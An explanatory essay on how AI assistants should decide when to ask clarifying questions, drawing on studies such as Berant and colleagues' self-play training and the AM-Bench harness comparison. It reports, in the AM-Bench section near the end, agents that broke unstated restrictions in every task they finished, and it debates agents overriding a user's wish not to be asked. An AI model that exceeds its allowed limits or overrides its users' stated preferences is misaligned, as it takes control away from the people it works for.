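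The calculation is reassuring only if each silence is independent of the others and people don't change. In practice, silences cluster. Seven questions sent during an afternoon of meetings may all go unanswered for the same reason, and the assistant then mistakes a passing state for a lasting preference. If it counted the afternoon as one ignored question, its estimate would be 8/11, or 73%, and it would keep asking. BusyBody, a program by Horvitz and colleagues, took the opposite approach and recorded a person as busy if they ignored a prompt while using the computer or talking. This could be wrong too, because some people ignore such prompts even when they have time.

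### Ways to keep learning

The simplest remedy is to ask an occasional question even when it doesn't seem worthwhile. If the assistant asks at one in every 20 opportunities, a user who never answers loses 1 minute per 20 opportunities, an average of 3 seconds per opportunity. For a user who has gone back to answering 80% of questions, staying silent wastes 36 seconds per opportunity. Two answers in a row, which would take about 40 opportunities to get, would raise the estimated answer rate to 10/19, or 53%, and the assistant would resume normal questioning.

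The assistant should choose these questions by how much time an answer would save, rather than send them at random. If it estimates a 47% chance that the user will answer, a question whose answer saves 2 minutes isn't worth asking, but one whose answer saves 10 minutes has an expected gain of 3.7 minutes. Asking the important questions saves time on average and gives the assistant more evidence about the user. That evidence may mislead, since people who answer important questions might still ignore trivial ones, so the assistant should estimate the two rates separately.

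The assistant could also give old evidence less weight, much as Kapoor and Horvitz's most successful version could set aside outdated answers. If seven ignored questions count as only 3.5 a month later, the estimate rises to 8/13.5, or 59%, and asking becomes worthwhile again. Someone who really dislikes questions would then have to ignore about three more every month before the assistant stopped.

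An explicit setting avoids this guesswork. Hui and Boutilier's editor had a slider for more or fewer suggestions. BusyBody let users turn off its prompts for an hour, for a day or until they turned them back on, and these choices help distinguish users who are temporarily busy from those who dislike being asked. An assistant could also offer such a choice after a user ignores three questions, instead of asking more and inferring a preference from the user's silence. Developers can also set the cost of a question for a whole deployment, but one value can't fit every user.

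The assistant can also learn from what users do, without asking them. If a user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut, the email add-on described earlier, assumed that the message was the reason, so it didn't need to ask whether the user had wanted to schedule a meeting. Fogarty planned to learn from how people reacted to notifications, such as by ignoring, hovering over or clicking on them.

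For an AI assistant, corrections are probably the most useful evidence of this kind. Suppose the assistant has stopped asking and guesses wrong, and the user spends 5 minutes fixing a mistake that one answer would have prevented. If such mistakes are typical, an answer saves 5 minutes instead of 2, and asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an answer is above 20%. The estimated chance is still 47%, so asking would save a net 1.4 minutes or so on average, and the assistant should start asking again.

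Corrections show how much a question would have helped, but not whether the user would have welcomed it. Some people would rather fix a draft than answer questions about it, even if fixing it takes longer. A lack of corrections is also weak evidence that the assistant guessed right, since participants in Zheng and colleagues' study accepted about half of the faulty answers they saw without asking for changes.

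### Should "never ask me" always mean never?

The case for always obeying a user who has told an agent never to ask questions is that users know better than the agent how an interruption affects their day. The agent's estimates can be badly wrong, and in Dong and colleagues' experiment they were least reliable when questions were most costly. If the agent overrides the user's wish whenever it thinks a question is worthwhile, the user can't rely on being left undisturbed. People also value reliability for its own sake. In a four-user trial of Hui and Boutilier's editor, one user ranked both adaptive versions below the versions that always or never made suggestions, because he couldn't predict when suggestions would appear.

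One objection to taking "never" literally is that people who say it are thinking of ordinary questions. The literal meaning is that no benefit could justify a question, but hardly anyone would refuse a one-minute question that prevents ten hours of repairs. Sun and colleagues' penalty is close to this literal reading because it makes one question as bad as failing the whole task.

Even when the stakes are high, the agent doesn't always need to ask a question. As with the slides for investors, it can hold back the one step that can't be undone and explain why in its final report. This delays the step, but it avoids serious harm without interrupting the user. A user who doesn't want clarifying questions may still expect to approve payments, so the agent can't treat that preference as permission to do anything it likes.

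The objection is much stronger when waiting is harmful too. For example, a bill may be due tonight, with two accounts it could be paid from and a penalty for paying late or from the wrong one. Asking one question is then easier to defend than guessing or missing the payment. When the user first states the wish not to be asked, the agent can ask whether it also applies to urgent decisions that are hard to undo. The user is present to answer then, and will have agreed to any later exception.

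Preferences can also change, or be mistaken from the start. *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (Hui and Boutilier, 2008) points out that most methods for finding out what help people want ask them to imagine a situation instead of experiencing it. Opinions may also depend on the quality of the questions people have already been asked. In Kapoor and Horvitz's survey, all nine people whose program prompted when it was uncertain wanted prompts limited to a training period, compared with five of the ten whose program prompted least. The groups are small and the pattern isn't consistent, since only four of the eight respondents who had received random prompts wanted the limit.

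A user who turned questions off because an older model asked bad ones might welcome them from a better model. The setting should therefore be easy to revisit, but the agent shouldn't assume that the user has changed their mind. It can mention the setting without interrupting the user, for example in the report it delivers with the finished work: "Three of my assumptions needed correcting this week. You can turn questions back on in settings."

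## Telling a model how much asking a deployment allows

A setting that controls how much a model asks helps only if the model follows it and has information about what kind of job it is doing. Suppose a company uses one model in three places. Its accountants consult the model in a chat window. An overnight job uses the model to prepare payments for 200 invoices. In a pipeline, one program sends the model each incoming email, and another files the email under whatever category the model returns.

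Suppose an invoice comes from "Miller Ltd", and the company has two suppliers with that name. In a chat, the model should ask which one it is. In an overnight batch of 200 invoices, it should set that invoice aside and process the other 199. If an email from Miller Ltd reaches an automated pipeline, nobody will read a question about it. The invoice and the email look the same in every setting, so somebody has to tell the model which setting it is in.

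### Five kinds of signal

The most flexible signal is a written instruction. "Nobody will read your messages until 8am. Prepare the payments you're sure of and list the rest" specifies when someone will be there and what the model should do until then. Vague instructions are less effective. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, telling models to ask sparingly reduced the burden on users much less than a hard limit did.

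A mode lets the user set a switch instead of writing an instruction, which is easier but gives the model less information. An on/off switch for questions can't convey that "someone will be here at 8am". A mode may also cover less than the user thinks. For example, full auto-approval in Claude Code removes permission requests but not other questions.

If the harness includes a tool for asking questions, the model can infer that someone may answer, but not how soon. The tool would be more useful if it also reported when the user was next available, so the model could estimate how long a question would stall the work. Removing the tool doesn't reliably prevent questions, since the model can still write one in its final message and stop working.

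A developer can also state the cost of a question as a number and have the model weigh it against the benefit of asking. The model could then adapt to each request, but only if it interprets the number correctly. A hard limit on questions doesn't depend on the model's interpretation, because the harness enforces it, but it counts a trivial question the same as a vital one.

### What the developers' defaults are

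OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to ask when an action depends on assumptions about the user's intent, and to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the cost of asking.

OpenAI once planned an explicit setting for this. Its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) announced a first draft in which developers could set "interactive" to true or false. True, the default, meant a chatty style with clarifying questions. False meant minimal formatting and no chatty behaviour, which suits output that a program will read. This single setting controlled both style and clarifying questions, but a programmer may want bare code with no commentary and still be happy to answer a question about it.

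According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by February 2025 OpenAI treated stating assumptions, asking clarifying questions and serving interactive chat as guidelines. Guidelines are defaults that a developer or user can change. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. The summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to the rules on asking, though it mentions a few small changes that it doesn't specify.

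When Anthropic's agents use their tool for asking clarifying questions, they stop and wait for an answer, which is a reasonable default when the user is at a screen. In the overnight job, a question about Miller Ltd at 11pm would hold up every remaining invoice until morning, unless the developer had removed the tool or set the software to reply automatically.

### Stating the cost as a number

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, tested whether a model can adjust to a stated cost. Their assistant could answer one reading of a question, answer several readings at once, or ask a clarifying question first. It tried to maximise

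reward = accuracy − α × questions asked − β × words in the final answer.

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the wording of the final answer matches that of the correct answer. The prompt gave the model the cost of a question (α) and the cost of a word (β).

In one of the prompt's examples, a user asks when the first *Harry Potter* came out, which could mean the book or the film. Suppose the two meanings are equally likely, an answer giving a single year takes one word, and an answer covering both takes 15. The expected rewards are then as follows.

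| Cost of a question (α) | Cost of a word (β) | Guess | Ask | Answer both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 49.9 | 89.9 | 98.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 45 | 85 | 25 |
| 60 | 5 | 45 | 35 | 25 |

The best choice differs in each row, even though the user's question and the model's uncertainty stay the same. A long answer is a small burden on a large screen but a bigger one when the assistant reads it aloud to a driver.

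### Training by self-play

Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, on conversations between two copies of itself. One copy played a user who knew the intended reading of the question. The other played the assistant, which saw only the question, the two costs and, for some questions, a document. The assistant could ask at most one clarifying question. The simulated user answered it without revealing the full reading, then took its final answer from the assistant's reply.

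They ran 192 conversations per question, with α set at random to 0, 2 or 20 and β to 0.1, 0.7 or 5. They then found the approach that earned the highest average reward across all readings of the question at those values of α and β, and trained the assistant on the best conversations that used it, because training simply on the conversations with the highest rewards would have taught it to copy lucky guesses. They did this three times, each time with the newly trained assistant.

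This step mattered most on AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answered from memory. One question is how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could mean the men's team or the women's. After one round of training, the average reward on ambiguous questions was 2.0 with this step and −11.5 without it.

The other dataset, PACIFIC, consists of questions about financial documents that only the assistant can see. A user might ask for the net carrying amount of long-term debt without knowing that the table gives it for two years. The results below are for ambiguous questions, averaged over all nine combinations of costs.

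| | AmbigQA: reward | AmbigQA: accuracy | AmbigQA: asked | PACIFIC: reward | PACIFIC: accuracy | PACIFIC: asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the costs | −34.5 | 16.2 | 67% | 11.5 | 55.3 | 18% |
| Told the costs, reasons before acting | −20.1 | 16.4 | 54% | 33.0 | 50.0 | 16% |
| Always answers one reading at once | 1.3 | 14.3 | 0% | 42.4 | 52.3 | 0% |
| Always asks, then answers | −9.6 | 16.3 | 100% | 45.5 | 62.7 | 100% |
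| Trained | 6.6 | 19.9 | 40% | 54.3 | 65.7 | 43% |

The untrained model would have received more reward by ignoring the costs and answering at once. The rewards in the first two rows are very low partly because the setting is extreme. At 5 points per word, a 20-word answer loses 100 points. If a wrong answer wastes a minute, 5 points per word is equivalent to three seconds per word, which is far slower than people read or listen.

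Before training, always asking raised accuracy by only 2 points on AmbigQA, compared with 10 on PACIFIC. On AmbigQA, the small model often couldn't give the right answer even when the user's meaning was clear, so its questions were barely worth asking at a cost of 2. On PACIFIC, the document contained the answer, and the assistant could find it once it had worked out where to look.

The trained model also asked clarifying questions in response to 26% of the unambiguous questions on AmbigQA and 21% on PACIFIC. Asking carried no penalty in a third of the settings, so the model had little reason to avoid it there.

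### Models that misread the number

Berant and colleagues also gave the AmbigQA questions to two more capable Google models without training them. The table shows how often each model asked a question.

| | Question costs 0 | Question costs 2 | Question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |

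Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice as often when questions carried a high penalty as when they carried none. The prompt included the reward formula, a statement that the model's behaviour should depend on the penalties, and examples. The untrained Gemma model made the same mistake on AmbigQA. These models may have interpreted a large number beside "clarification questions" as a sign that questions were important, but the experiment didn't test this.

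The newer Gemini 3 Flash gave several answers less often when words cost more, but it adjusted too little. The rate fell from 67% when words cost 0.1 points to 58% when they cost 5. On ambiguous questions, its average reward was −19.9, below the older Gemini's −15.4, even though its answers were more accurate. GPT-4.1 responded just as weakly to the cost of questions in Dong and colleagues' experiment.

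A model that asks fewer questions may be dropping the wrong ones. In cases where raising α from 0 to 20 changed the best approach, Berant and colleagues found that the trained model made the correct change 45% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. When the cost of words rose from 0.1 to 5, the figures were only 9% and 14%.

The trained model performed well with costs it hadn't seen in training. Its rates of asking and of giving several answers changed smoothly between the training values. To use such a model, a company would have to convert its own costs to the same scale. If a question takes q minutes and a wrong result wastes h minutes, then α is 100q/h. For the sales summary, α is 50 in the chat and about 0.6 for the three-hour agent. The agent's value falls between two of the training values, but the chat's is far above the highest, and the reported results don't cover costs that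 high.

All the tests used short factual questions and a simulated user, so they are weak evidence about agents on long jobs. A developer who wants to use a numerical cost can run a few dozen typical requests at a low value and a high one, then check whether the model asks fewer questions at the high value and which ones it drops.

### The same model in different harnesses

Moving a model from one harness to another can also change how often it asks. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or preparing a sales report. Each task had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a restriction was either ambiguous or missing. Agents received no reply when they asked for something.

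The table shows the share of runs on incomplete tasks in which the agent made a request. Each figure covers 864 runs. GPT-5.5 identified the requests, and the researchers audited its labels. The count does not separate clarifying questions from permission requests.

| | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13% | 10% | 33% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
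| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7% | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13% | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 | 12% | 10% | 32% | 6% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro made requests in 3% of its runs in OpenClaw and 47% in NullClaw. NullClaw accounts for most of the difference between harnesses. The other three average between 8% and 11%, and without NullClaw the choice of model affects the request rate more than the choice of harness. But the same harness can affect models in opposite ways, since OpenClaw is the harness where DeepSeek V4 Pro asked least and GPT-5.6 Sol asked most.

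The study doesn't show what caused these differences. The harnesses vary in how they assemble the model's context and how much freedom they give it. Huang and colleagues ran Codex in a non-interactive mode with approvals turned off, so its figures may be lower than they would be with a user present. NullClaw's agents also asked more often when nothing was missing from the task, by about 6 percentage points, compared with 17 points when something was.

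To estimate how answers would have affected success, the researchers replaced the result of each run that included a request with the average for the same model, harness and task when the instructions were complete. Without answers, agents succeeded in 22% of runs in Codex and 20% in NullClaw. With answers, the estimated rates were 30% in Codex and 36% in NullClaw. A company that compares harnesses on unattended runs could therefore pick the wrong one for staff who are available to answer questions.

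The estimate assumes that every answer supplies everything the agent was missing, and it leaves out delay and the burden on the user. It is therefore probably an upper bound on the value of NullClaw's extra requests.

### When the developer and the user disagree

Suppose the company that makes the invoice software tells the model never to ask questions, and an accountant writes, "Check with me if you're unsure about a supplier." Under the chain of command described in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, both the developer and the user can change the default on clarifying questions, but the developer's instructions outrank the user's, so the model should follow the company's instruction.

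The best argument for this order is that the developer knows what the software can do. If the software can't deliver questions, the accountant won't get any, even if they want them. The developer may also be paying for the machines that sit idle during a pause. But the accountant has to answer the questions and usually fix the mistakes, so they are in a better position to choose if the developer only wanted the product to feel fast.

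Conflict can also arise when the developer requires questions that the user doesn't want. For example, the developer may require the model to confirm any change to a supplier's bank details, while the accountant asks it to stop interrupting. The accountant should be able to switch off a question about the layout of a report, but not a check that protects the company from fraud.

In both cases, the developer needs to tell the model whether an instruction is a firm rule or a starting point, for example by writing, "Always confirm changes to bank details. Otherwise, ask up to three questions per job, or fewer if the user prefers." This sets the limits that the developer has reason to control and leaves the rest to the person answering the questions. If the developer forbids questions altogether, the model should tell the accountant before it starts, so that they can add the missing details to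 the request.

### When nobody can answer

An agent that can't get an answer it needs should first separate the part of the job that depends on that answer. In the overnight run, that part is a single invoice, and the agent can leave a specific question about it for the morning, such as "Is this invoice from Miller Ltd in Leeds or Miller Ltd in York?"

The agent can still file the invoice in the folder it assumes is right and record that assumption, but it should hold the payment. The developer can decide in advance what the agent should do when a delay would also be harmful, for instance by letting it make the payment it thinks is more likely to be correct, up to a set amount.

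The pipeline needs an output that means "I can't tell", such as an "unresolved" category. Without one, the model has to guess a category or write a question where the next program expects a category. That program might crash, or it might treat a question like "Which Miller Ltd do you mean?" as the name of a category. Emails marked "unresolved" can go to a person, and the company can count them.

In Huang and colleagues' tasks with a missing goal, agents succeeded in only 12.5% of runs, yet they processed about 12% more text on average than with complete instructions. An unattended agent that lacks a goal should look briefly for one in the material it has and, if it doesn't find one, end the run and state what it needs.

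The missing answer may also be about what the agent is allowed to do, and agents rarely notice when they lack this information. When Huang and colleagues left out a restriction, agents made a request in only 5% of runs. They finished 77.5% of the tasks and broke the restriction in every task they finished. The test was harsh, because an agent can't obey a rule it has never seen, and one of the altered prompts encouraged the agent to use any material that looked useful. Developers therefore can't rely on an agent's questions to reveal restrictions they forgot to write down. An agent that does realise it needs permission shouldn't take silence as a yes, however long it has waited.
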